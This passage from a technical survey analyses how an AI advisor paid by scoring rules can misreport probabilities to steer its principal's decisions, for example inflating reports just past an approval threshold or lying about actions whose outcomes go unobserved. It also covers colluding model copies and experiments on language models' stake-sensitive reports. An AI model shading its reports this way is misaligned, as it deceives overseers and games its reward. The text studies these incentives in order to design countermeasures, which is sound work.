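Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, then under the Brier score the gap between the report and the resulting probability is at most L times the report's distance from one half. In the example, this bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the actual gap between 0.8 and 0.725. When L is below 1, f has only one fixed point, and the report's distance from that point is at most L/(1 − L) times its distance from one half. In the example, this bound is 0.1, which also equals the actual distance.

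For events with two outcomes, the principal can make the gap as small as they like by choosing a different proper score. In general, the gap is at most L times the largest value of |G′|/G″. If G′(x) = e^(25x), that ratio is 1/25 everywhere, so with L at 0.25 the gap is at most 0.01. But this score penalizes a small error near a probability of 2/3 about 65 times as heavily as an equal error near 1/2, so a model trained on it would learn little about some probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such tight bounds is similarly lopsided.

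With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small. When L is small, even the best score can leave an error at least proportional to L. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated forms of influence, the average distance between the best report under the Brier score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

None of these bounds applies to a threshold. In the rollout example, raising the report from 0.299 to 0.3 changes the chance of an outage by 0.55, a slope of magnitude 550. Halving the step doubles the slope, so no finite L is large enough. Perdomo makes the same point about schools that use a cutoff to decide which students get help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such jumps as common in practice, but *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) says researchers have not yet studied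 the setting widely.

A softer rule makes f continuous but may not change the advisor's behaviour much. Suppose the probability of a halt rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the report rises from 0.25 to 0.35. An honest report now exists at about 0.304, and the company halts 54% of the time when it receives that report. But the slope of f has magnitude 5.5, so the bound allows errors larger than any that could occur. The advisor prefers to report 0.35, which guarantees a halt and cuts the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.14.

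### Changing the payment or the choice of report

One response is to audit the advisor. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the event's original probability. In the 0.7 example, a penalty of 2(r − 0.7)² lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.72. Chan proves that, in two models of gradual influence, adding such a penalty to a strictly proper score cannot make honesty optimal unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Otherwise, because the penalty is almost flat near the honest report, a small enough departure from honesty gains more by influencing the event than it loses to the penalty.

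If the principal drops the score and pays a flat fee, the audit penalty is the advisor's only incentive, so honesty is optimal. But the auditor must be able to detect departures from the true probability, and Chan leaves open how to penalize an algorithm for them. In the rollout example, the auditor would also have to decide whether the true probability is 0.6 or 0.05.

A second approach removes the reward for predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, score the gap between a forecast and the probability that results from it, which they estimate from repeated outcomes. If n cases share a report r and the event happens in a fraction m of them, the charge is

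(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The second term cancels the part of the first that comes from chance, so the average penalty is (f(r) − r)². With this penalty, an advisor would honestly report 0.2 for a rollout with a 0.2 chance of an outage. It would have no reason to prefer one honest report about the bank over the other. Where no honest report exists, it would still report 0.3. The method also needs several cases with the same probabilities, but a particular bank fails only once.

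A third approach takes the choice of report away from the predictor. Bengio and colleagues have their predictor estimate what would happen after each possible report. Separate code then chooses among the fixed points using written criteria that people can audit, such as lower predicted harm. If there is no fixed point, the code picks a report with a small remaining error. It would report 0.2 for the bank. For the rollout it would report 0.3, like the score-seeking advisor, because every other report leaves an error larger than 0.25.

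Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that a capable system could exploit any freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that result when people act on any part of it or without an answer, and it must be the smallest such set.

Suppose the company halts the rollout if any number in the set reaches 0.3. If it receives no answer, the rollout continues and the chance of an outage is 0.6. Acting on 0.6, the company halts and the chance falls to 0.05, but acting on 0.05, it continues and the chance returns to 0.6. No single number is correct, but an answer still exists, which is the set {0.05, 0.6}. For the bank, the smallest set contains only 0.2, because the investor leaves its deposits in place when it hears nothing. A variant that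 includes every honest report gives {0.2, 0.9}.

### Asking for one probability per decision

The set {0.05, 0.6} contains both of the numbers the company needs, but doesn't show which belongs to which decision. The company can ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outage if the rollout continues and the probability if the company halts it. The honest answers are 0.6 and 0.05 respectively, and they stay correct whatever the company does next.

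Boeken and colleagues give a general condition under which asking for a separate probability for each possible decision works. The report must affect the event only through the decision, and nothing else may influence both the decision and the event. The probability of the event given each decision then doesn't depend on the report, so exactly one pair of answers is correct. In their example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and many cases occur if and only if there is no distancing. Any single forecast would therefore be wrong, but the correct pair is 100% without distancing and 0% with it.

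A report can affect the event it predicts even when it doesn't change the action. For example, if engineers watch a rollout more closely after seeing a report of 0.25, the chance of an outage depends on the report even if the rollout continues. The company could prevent this by giving the reported probabilities only to the code that applies the threshold rule.

Two probabilities also lead to better decisions than one. Suppose another rollout has a 0.6 chance of an outage if it continues and 0.55 if the company halts it. A threshold of 0.3 on the first number would halt the rollout, although halting lowers the chance by only 0.05. A company with both numbers can compare them and halt only if halting lowers the chance by at least 0.25, the break-even point when an outage costs four times as much as a halt. Similarly, the investor would learn that its own withdrawal is the main danger to the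 bank.

Only one of the two answers can be checked against an outcome. If the company halts the rollout, it never finds out what would have happened had it continued, so an ordinary score can't penalise a false answer about continuing. In the earlier rollout example, the chance of an outage is 0.2 if the rollout continues and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the advisor reports these probabilities honestly, the company continues and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the advisor instead reports 0.3 and 0.05, the company halts, only the second answer is scored, and the expected loss falls to 0.0475.

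When the advisor gave a single number, a false report that caused a halt carried a penalty of 0.0625, which protected rollouts with less than about a 0.126 chance of an outage. That penalty no longer applies, so if the chance of an outage after a halt is 0.05, the advisor gains from halting every rollout whose chance would otherwise be between 0.05 and 0.95. Above 0.95, it gains from letting the rollout continue, because a nearly certain outage is even easier to predict. If the chance is 0.97, it can say truthfully that an outage is very likely and falsely that a halt would reduce the chance only to 0.9. The company then continues the rollout and can check only the first answer, which is accurate.

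## Scoring when only the chosen action's outcome is seen

The same gap in the evidence exists under a plain threshold rule. When the software company blocks a code change, nobody learns whether the change would have worked, so the company can't score the report. The earlier repairs assumed that every outcome became known. If the company can score reports only on the changes it releases, the advisor's report also determines whether the advisor is scored. The payment can then give the advisor a stake in the decision even if it had none before.

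### How the score becomes a stake

Suppose the company awards the advisor 1 − (r − y)² points after each release, where r is the reported probability that the change works and y is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. A blocked change gets no points. If the advisor believes the probability is p, below 0.8, but reports 0.8, it expects 0.36 + 0.6p points. This is positive even if the advisor is certain the change will fail, while an honest report gets no points because the company blocks the change. The advisor therefore reports at least 0.8 for every change, and the company releases them all and loses 1.5 per change on average.

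If the company instead uses the plain Brier charge, (r − y)², the advisor avoids releases. With a belief of 0.95, it faces an average charge of 0.0475 for an honest report but no charge for a report of 0.79, because the change never goes live. The advisor has a reason to block every change unless it is certain of success. The company therefore releases almost nothing and gives up the 0.1 per proposal that it would earn with honest reports.

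In the original setting, no report could change the p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier penalty. Now that part applies only after a release, which gives the advisor an unwanted incentive to prevent one. Increasing the accuracy weight doesn't help, because it increases this incentive in the same proportion.

### A payment for one action and a safe alternative

A payment that works must be worth more than zero to an honest advisor above the threshold and less than zero to a dishonest one below it. The tangent construction provides one. Let G(x) be 0 up to t and (x − t)² above it. The tangent is flat below t, so the company pays nothing there. For reports of t or more, it pays

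(r − t)² + 2(r − t)(y − r).

An advisor with belief p that reports r ≥ t expects

(r − t)² + 2(r − t)(p − r) = (p − t)² − (r − p)².

If p is above t, reporting r = p earns (p − t)², and every other report earns less. If p is below t, any report above t is further from p than t is, so its expected payment is negative. An honest report then earns zero, which is the best the advisor can do.

When the threshold t is 0.8, a report of 0.9 scores 0.03 if the change works and −0.17 if it fails. The expected score for that report is 0.01 if the advisor believes the change has a 0.9 probability of working, and −0.02 if it believes the probability is 0.75.

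Honesty is strictly best only when the advisor's belief is above t. With t = 0.8, an advisor with a belief of 0.1 earns zero whether it reports 0.1, 0.7 or exactly 0.8. No other payment can make honesty strictly best below t, because it can't depend on an outcome that nobody sees. Other readers therefore can't rely on reports below 0.8, even from an advisor with no stake in the action. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, characterise all the payments that make honesty optimal in this setting. Their payments use the same kind of convex function, but it must be flat in the forecast for any action that the principal will not take.

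### The free claim at the threshold

Under this rule, a report of exactly t (here 0.8) triggers the action but pays zero whatever the outcome, so an advisor that gains anything from a release will report 0.8 for every belief below 0.8. When the company could see every outcome, a stake of 0.01β made the advisor inflate only beliefs above 0.7, but here a millionth of that stake is enough to get every change released.

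Requiring a report strictly above 0.8 barely helps. An advisor that believes the probability is 0.5 can report 0.801 and lose only 0.0006β in expectation.

Raising the bar by √(γ/β) to 0.9, as in the earlier repair, does help, provided that the company still uses 0.8 in the payment formula. Including its stake of 0.01β, an advisor that reports 0.9 expects

0.1β(2p − 1.7) + 0.01β = 0.2β(p − 0.8).

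This is positive if p is above 0.8 and negative if it is below, so the company again releases exactly the changes it should. The company must not also put 0.9 into the payment formula, because claiming 0.9 would then cost the advisor nothing.

The other repair, charging the advisor for each release, becomes riskier. If the company underestimates the stake by 10%, the advisor keeps a net gain of 0.001β from each release, so it pushes every change through. If the company overestimates the stake by 10%, it loses only the good changes with probabilities between 0.8 and about 0.832. A company that can't see the outcomes of blocked changes should therefore charge too much rather than too little. With the raised threshold, a 10% underestimate lets through changes with probabilities down to about 0.795, much as it did when every outcome was visible.

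### Choosing between several actions

Often the principal chooses among several actions and sees the outcome of only the one it takes. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) studies a principal who asks for each action's chance of success and always takes the one with the highest reported chance.

Hudson retells an example of theirs in which one action has a 0.5 chance of success and another has a 0.25 chance. If the advisor is honest, the principal takes the better action, and the advisor's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the advisor says the better action has only a 0.2 chance, the principal takes the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. As in the rollout example, the principal sees no outcome that would expose the lie.

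Othman and Sandholm found a scoring rule that removes this incentive to misreport. The advisor scores 2r − r² if the chosen action succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is the reported chance of success for that action. This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. If the advisor believes the chance is p and reports it honestly, its expected score is p². That is 0.25 for the better action and 0.0625 for the worse one, so the advisor now expects a higher score when the principal takes the better action.

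The bonus is essential. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats success and failure alike, as the Brier and log scores do, can always lead such a principal to its best action. They also proved that if the principal always picks its action with certainty, no payment can make honesty about every action strictly best, because the advisor has no reason to be accurate about actions the principal will not take.

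### What one advisor can be made to reveal

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask how much a principal who always follows a single expert's recommendation can learn from that expert. They prove that a payment can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and about that action's expected value to the principal, but that also strictly rewarding honesty about other features of the outcome, such as the chance of one particular result, sometimes encourages a bad recommendation.

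Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1/4 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. The restriction loses the software company no information, because its changes either work or fail. A release is worth 5p − 4 on average, so anyone who knows the expected value can calculate p.

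Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's payoff. If the company sells shares at gradually rising prices, an expert that expects a payoff of 0.5 buys until the price reaches 0.5, so the number of shares it buys reveals its estimate. The expert makes more profit when the expected payoff is higher, so it also recommends the best action.

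The payment for a single action has this form too, since it equals

2(r − t)(y − t) − (r − t)².

With t at 0.8, y − t is one fifth of the company's payoff from a release. The advisor in effect receives 2(r − t) times y − t, minus (r − t)². At r = t both terms are zero, so the advisor has no stake in whether the change works and loses nothing by claiming exactly 0.8.

The company can fix this by giving the advisor some free shares. On top of the payment above, the advisor would gain 0.12β when a released change works and lose 0.48β when it fails. Falsely claiming 0.8 then lowers its expected payment by 0.6β(0.8 − p), so an advisor with a stake of 0.01β gets a change released only if its belief is above about 0.783. The combined payment equals the ordinary Brier score plus a fee of 0.16β for each release. The table compares the payments in this section.

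| Payment after a release | Lowest belief released, no stake | Lowest belief released, stake of 0.01β | Loss per proposal with that stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, β[1 − (r − y)²] | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Brier charge, β(r − y)² | 1 | 0.990 | 0.090 |
| Payment built from (x − t)² | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| The same, with the bar raised to 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The same, with the bar at 0.8 and free shares | 0.8 | 0.783 | 0.0007 |

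The shares do well in both columns, and the company can use them without knowing the stake, but it has to measure its own payoff. Hudson objects that principals often can't specify what they value, and that an outcome may change the principal's values or its ability to report them. The principal has to value only the outcome that occurs, which is easier than valuing every possible outcome in advance. But an advisor paid this way still gains from anything that makes the outcome look better than it is.

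### Giving every action a chance

A principal that wants honest forecasts for all its actions can choose among them partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that if every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the advisor reports, a suitable payment makes honesty about all of them strictly best for the advisor. The payment is the accuracy score for the chosen action divided by the probability of choosing it. If an action has a one in a hundred chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by a hundred when it is chosen, so on average its forecast counts as much as if the action were certain to be chosen.

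They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions that the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless those questions carry proportionally more weight.

Chen and colleagues also prove that this randomness is necessary for the advisor's expected score to be independent of how the principal chooses. With a single expert there are exceptions, but even then the principal has to randomise after almost every possible report. The principal can set the probabilities after seeing the forecasts, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen and the payment uses the actual probabilities.

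The software company could release 1% of the changes that fall below its threshold and multiply the Brier charge by 100 for those releases. The advisor's expected charge would then be the same as if every outcome were visible. With a stake of 0.01β, the advisor would again inflate its report only when its belief is between about 0.7 and 0.8, and the earlier repairs would still work.

With honest reports, these random releases cost the company 0.016 per proposal, about a sixth of what it earns. Releasing only 0.1% would cut the cost to 0.0016 but make the charges rarer and larger. An advisor that reports 0.5 would face a charge of 250β one time in a thousand, instead of 25β one time in a hundred. Hudson points out that the amount of training data needed grows without limit as the release probabilities shrink.

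Some actions are too dangerous to take even rarely. Suppose a failed change could destroy customer data at a cost of 10,000. If a change has a 50% chance of failing, releasing it one time in a thousand would cost 5 on average, five times what a working change earns. The company may also refuse to release such a change when the draw selects it, and an advisor that expects this refusal can lie about the change without risk. Trying blocked changes on a realistic copy of the system would avoid much of this cost, but many decisions have no such copy.

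### Advisors who revise one forecast in turn

Dividing by the probability also matters in decision markets, which apply a market scoring rule to forecasts for several actions. Each advisor again receives its own score minus its predecessor's, but only forecasts for the chosen action count.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last advisor agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If it says so, the company chooses wind, and the advisor earns nothing because it has not improved the forecast for wind. If it also claims wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the advisor expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

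Othman and Sandholm's bonus for success can still give an advisor a reason to misreport. Suppose the current forecasts of success for two actions are 0.8 and 0.3, and an advisor believes the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If the advisor reports honestly, it earns nothing, because the principal still takes the first action. If it reports 0.81 for the second action, the principal takes that action and the advisor expects to earn about 0.2.

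Choosing the action at random isn't enough to make advisors honest either. Chen and Kash describe a principal who chooses between two actions in proportion to their reported chances, with a payment that would make a single advisor honest. If the market already shows the correct chances, 0.8 and 0.7, the next advisor does best by changing both to 0.75. This slightly lowers its own expected score, but it lowers the previous forecast's expected score, which is subtracted from its own, by more. Dividing each score by the probability with which the principal chose that action removes this incentive, because a forecast's expected score then doesn't depend on how likely the principal is to take each action.

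### Predictors that compete

Hudson's alternative is to ask two predictors the same questions and pay each one its accuracy score for the chosen action minus the other's, so the two payments sum to zero. If both predictors have the same beliefs and report them, each expects a payment of zero whichever action the principal takes, so neither gains from steering the principal towards an action with a predictable outcome.

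In the earlier rollout example, a single advisor gets the company to halt by reporting a 0.3 chance of an outage if the rollout continues, when the true chance is 0.2. Suppose a second predictor honestly reports 0.2 for continuing and 0.05 for halting, and the company uses the more favourable forecast for each action. The company then continues, and the lying predictor has an expected Brier penalty of 0.17, which is 0.01 worse than its rival's 0.16. If both predictors lie, either can gain a 0.01 advantage over the other by switching to the truth.

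It matters that the company uses the more favourable forecast. If it used the less favourable one, a single predictor could rule out a good action by forecasting that it would go badly. The company would not take the action, so no outcome would contradict the forecast. But an overly optimistic forecast leads the company to try the action, and the outcome exposes the error.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and that both predictors are honest about that action. Averaging two predictors' forecasts also works for a principal that maximises expected utility. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this result. The principal can also obtain honest forecasts for several actions by randomising only among those it finds acceptable, so it never has to take a dangerous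 action to keep the predictors honest.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences tended to choose the actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Training directly rewarded predictors for any accuracy they gained by influencing the choice.

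A predictor trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's payoff levelled off earlier and lower than it did with competing predictors, whose accuracy kept improving. In another test, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different versions of it reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for influence did. The competitors were versions of one network, so these tests give little evidence about predictors with very different information.

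### When the predictors differ, or want the same thing

The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson's longer account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that the incentive to steer the decision comes back if one of them doesn't know these probabilities. Suppose one predictor always answers 0.5, so its penalty is 0.25 whatever the company does. If the better-informed predictor is honest, the rollout continues and it expects to win by 0.09. If it instead reports 0.3 for continuing, the company halts and it expects to win by about 0.20.

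Hudson doubts that any payment can make predictors with private information honest from the start, but conjectures that repeated public forecasts could make their beliefs converge.

The models don't need equal knowledge if they divide the work differently. One can recommend an action and receive a share of the company's payoff, while the other forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. If the company follows the recommendation without waiting for the forecast, the forecaster can't influence the choice. The company must still measure its payoff, and it gets no forecasts for the rejected actions.

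Two copies of one model would have the same beliefs, but they compete only if each treats the other's report as fixed. An agent that follows causal decision theory would do this, because it considers only what its own choice causes. A model that expects its copy to give the same report as its own will expect a score of zero from any answer, so it has no reason to be accurate. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* describes it as an open problem to ensure that models treat each other's reports as fixed.

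Copies may also share a preference for one decision, which subtracting one score from the other does not cancel. Suppose each predictor gains γ when the company halts the rollout. If both report 0.3 for continuing, the company halts, and each predictor gets γ and a score of zero. A predictor that instead reported the truth would gain 0.01β for accuracy but lose γ. If γ exceeds 0.01β, neither has a reason to switch, so the false reports can persist even if the two never communicate.

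## What experiments with language models show

The formulas describe an advisor that maximises its payoff. Experiments have so far only partly answered whether language models behave this way. The clearest result is that optimisation can push a model's reports over a threshold without the model intending it.

### Selecting answers by their payoff

In the selection experiment mentioned earlier, Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, 30 factual questions and 30 programming exercises. The model answered each task 160 times. The researchers then took up to 32 of these answers at a time and kept the one with the highest score, which was

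−(r − y)² + w if r ≥ t, and −(r − y)² if r < t.

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bonus w corresponds to γ/β. The experiment had 540 configurations, combining six pool sizes, six bonuses from 0 to 4, three thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and five random seeds.

The researchers calculated the report r as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or word fragment in its answer. They chose this method because, when they asked the model to state a probability in an earlier version, 93% of the selected answers came with a confidence of 1 and the rest with 0.95.

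With no bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers cut the average Brier penalty from about 0.55 to 0.27. The largest bonus raised the penalty of the chosen answers by 0.113, or 41%, which undid about two fifths of that improvement. The bonus also caused the bunching described earlier. With the threshold at 0.7, 65.8% of the chosen reports on hard tasks (those the model got right less than 70% of the time) were just above the threshold, compared with about 19% with random selection or no selection.

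The scoring formula explains the cluster. Suppose every answer in the pool is wrong, so that a report of r is penalized by r². Without a bonus, the answer with the lowest report scores best. With a bonus above 0.49, a report of 0.7 scores better than a report of 0 or any report above 0.7. The selection therefore keeps the answer whose report is closest to the threshold from above.

Two variants show that the cluster just above the threshold depends on a real accuracy penalty. In one, the researchers selected reports without knowing which answers were correct, and replaced the Brier penalty with r(1 − r), which is small for any report near 0 or 1. The chosen reports then averaged 0.958, and only 2.5% of those on hard tasks fell just above the threshold. In the other, the researchers favoured higher reports among those that cleared the threshold. The chosen reports moved to the top of the range,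 so the clusters at 0.5 and 0.7 disappeared.

The researchers repeated the whole experiment with two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, and all five of their hypotheses held for both. The support for one hypothesis is weak, though. Reports were more inflated on hard tasks than on easy ones, but so were randomly chosen answers, because the models were already overconfident on hard tasks. The researchers also revised the tests for two hypotheses after first specifying them, and archived both versions.

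This experiment tests selection by a payoff, and the models made no strategic choice in it. They did not know the threshold and gained nothing by clearing it, and the researchers did the selecting using the answer key. The bonuses were also large. The smallest, 0.25, is 25 times the stake in the running example and, by the shading formula, would justify inflating a report by up to 0.5. All three models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment does not show how strongly larger models would be affected.

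### When gradient training would move the same way

Some developers pick the best of many answers in this way when a model is in use. More often, developers train the model, adjusting its weights in small steps so that rewarded outputs become more likely. The proof by Lovén and colleagues shows why such training can push reports in the same direction, although they did not run it.

The upward push comes from reports that clear the threshold by chance. If reports scatter symmetrically around the model's belief, the Brier score penalizes those above it as much as those equally far below, so the accuracy penalty alone does not counteract the initial upward shift.

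Symmetry matters here, and it can fail because reports can't go below 0 or above 1. A model with a low belief has more room to overshoot than to undershoot, so its high reports get the largest accuracy penalties. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the reports follow a bell curve centred on 0.2 with a spread of 0.15, cut off at 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.7. In that case, training pushes the reports down unless the stake is more than about 7.6 times the accuracy weight.

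Training also can't reward reports that never occur. If a model's estimate is 0.3 and its reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 3 in 10 million will reach a threshold of 0.8 by chance. In practice, training would not move such a model's reports to 0.8, even if a false report of 0.8 would earn a higher reward. With a sharp threshold and no random variation in reports, an honest report below the threshold is a local optimum, because a slightly higher report loses accuracy and still fails to win approval. Under a gradual approval rule, the honest report is not a local optimum, because any small increase above it brings a little more approval.

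Many training methods penalise a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. If that version reports honestly and stays fixed as the reference, a strong penalty limits how far the reports can shift. But some developers replace the reference with the newest version after each round of training. The next round's penalty is then measured from a model that has already shifted, so it slows the drift but does not stop it.

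### Whether a stated probability sums up what the model knows

A model is shading a probability only if it believes something different from what it reports. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, but they can check whether its stated probabilities fit its decisions.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the models the same evidence and asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains all of a model's information about the patient, adding the model's decision to that probability should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis.

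Adding the decision reduced the error of the predictions in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, but usually not by much. The average reduction was about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. For these three, the reduction was close to zero in several combinations. The decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception among the 16 combinations.

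A test like this could expose pooling. In the running example, the advisor reports 0.8 for every belief between 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose the company takes the changes that received this report and asks the same model, in a separate conversation, whether a firm with a break-even probability of 0.75 should release each one. If the model answers from its real belief, it will accept the changes it thinks have more than a 0.75 chance of success and refuse the rest. The accepted changes will then succeed more often than the refused ones, although the advisor reported 0.8 for all of them.

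Ordinary rounding would produce the same result, since a decision can depend on digits that the report leaves out. An advisor that misreports could also pass the test by basing its decisions on the inflated number. Yamin and colleagues say their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model. Passing shows only that the reports and decisions could have come from an advisor that believed the reports.

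In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked for a probability in some form, and the other 13 asked for a decision. The researchers represented a model's belief about each case as a single number, inferred that number from some of the model's answers, and used it to predict the others.

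For the most capable models, this number ordered 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable. Asking a capable model for a number is therefore a reasonable way to measure what guides its choices, at least where it has no evident reason to misreport.

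The probability a model reports for the same case varies from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about each case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each start. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had started with. A difference between single reports from two prompts is therefore poor evidence that the change in prompt caused it.

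### Whether models apply a threshold from the prompt

A principal could ask the model to apply the threshold itself. Smolin and Wilder tested this by stating thresholds from 5% to 33% in three equivalent ways. A threshold of 20%, for example, could also appear as a missed case being four times as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet that wins four points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, applied thresholds close to the stated ones in all three forms. The weaker models applied different thresholds depending on the wording, and often bet only at higher probabilities.

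Small models can look as though they follow a threshold when they don't. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Under the stated scoring rule, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. This is a rescaled form of the rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, so a model should again answer only if its confidence is above t.

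At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On 40% of the questions, one model abstained at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one, which no fixed set of beliefs could explain.

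The lack of a usable probability doesn't fully explain why the models failed to follow the threshold. Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but raising the threshold hardly changed how often they answered real questions.

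Moon also cites earlier work in which larger models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not as the rule required. In one case study, four leading models all scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by never answering.

Telling a model how to weigh errors and deferrals has a similarly uneven effect. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred from each model's diagnoses how heavily it weighed missed illnesses against false alarms and deferrals. They then told the model which weights to use and inferred its weights again. The inferred weights usually moved towards the stated ones, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings at high reasoning effort and in a quarter at minimal effort.

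The models were also poor at describing the weights they used in their decisions. The weights they reported matched between 24% and 60% of those decisions, while weights inferred from their behaviour matched between 61% and 82%. A principal will therefore learn more about whether an advisor leans towards action by observing its decisions than by asking it.

These results support comparing r with t in code outside the model. Moon also tested this, using the probability each model gave that its answer was true, corrected with labelled questions. As t rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and 4%, whereas with the "I abstain" line it stayed between 7% and 9%. But an outside threshold doesn't correct inaccurate probabilities. When Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the decisions at 0.75 were worse than never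 answering.

Training has partly helped. Moon trained one model to apply thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but it then answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But both versions went back to answering over 90% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 when the prompt asked for a reply of only a few words.

### Whether the number moves when only its consequences change

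The studies so far mostly vary what a model should do with a probability. Testing for shading requires checking whether the probability a model reports changes when the evidence stays the same. Deliberately underperforming on an evaluation would be similar, since the model would change its answer because of the answer's consequences.

In their revealed-preference study, Yamin and colleagues asked language models for the probability of an illness, with and without a statement of how bad each kind of mistake would be (the data are in an appendix). The severity of a mistake has no bearing on whether the patient is ill, so an ideal advisor would ignore it when reporting the probability. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two reports on the same patient.

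| Model | Same question repeated | Costs added to the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

For GPT-5 at high effort, adding the costs made little more difference than asking twice. For Llama, it made more than twice as much difference as asking twice. For every model except Llama, the reports given alongside the costs were also poorer summaries of what the model knew, because they left out more of the information about the diagnosis that its decisions revealed.

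Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, compared the probabilities that six small models reported with and without information about costs. They used 200 cases from 20 areas, including finance, medicine and equipment failure. For each case, they first asked for the probability of an event five times without mentioning costs. In new conversations, they gave the same evidence with one of five pairs of costs, which implied thresholds from 0.09 to 0.91, and asked for a probability and an action. They presented the costs in eight different wordings, such as insurance, trading and a choice to intervene. The models changed their probabilities when costs were included, and also chose actions that conflicted with the probabilities they had just stated.

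The researchers measured the absolute distance between the second report and the average of the first five, so random variation counts as movement. For instance, if single reports have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average distance will be about 0.044 even when the payoffs have no effect. The researchers estimated this noise for each model and reported only the movement in excess of it.

The researchers then trained the models to repeat the probability they had given before seeing any payoffs, and to choose the action that followed from it. This made the models substantially more coherent, often even in areas and wordings left out of the training. The method could make an advisor's reports less sensitive to the stakes. It would not correct a probability that was inflated from the start, because the model is trained to repeat it.

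Neither experiment is a clean test of shading. The costs applied to a decision that the model itself was making or considering, and no outside rule acted on its report. Nothing gave the model a stake in a particular action. The published measures show how far the reports moved, but not whether they moved towards the side of the threshold that would produce a preferred decision. The results establish that stated probabilities can depend on the stakes, especially in weaker models, but the cause could simply be confusion between how likely something is and how much it matters.

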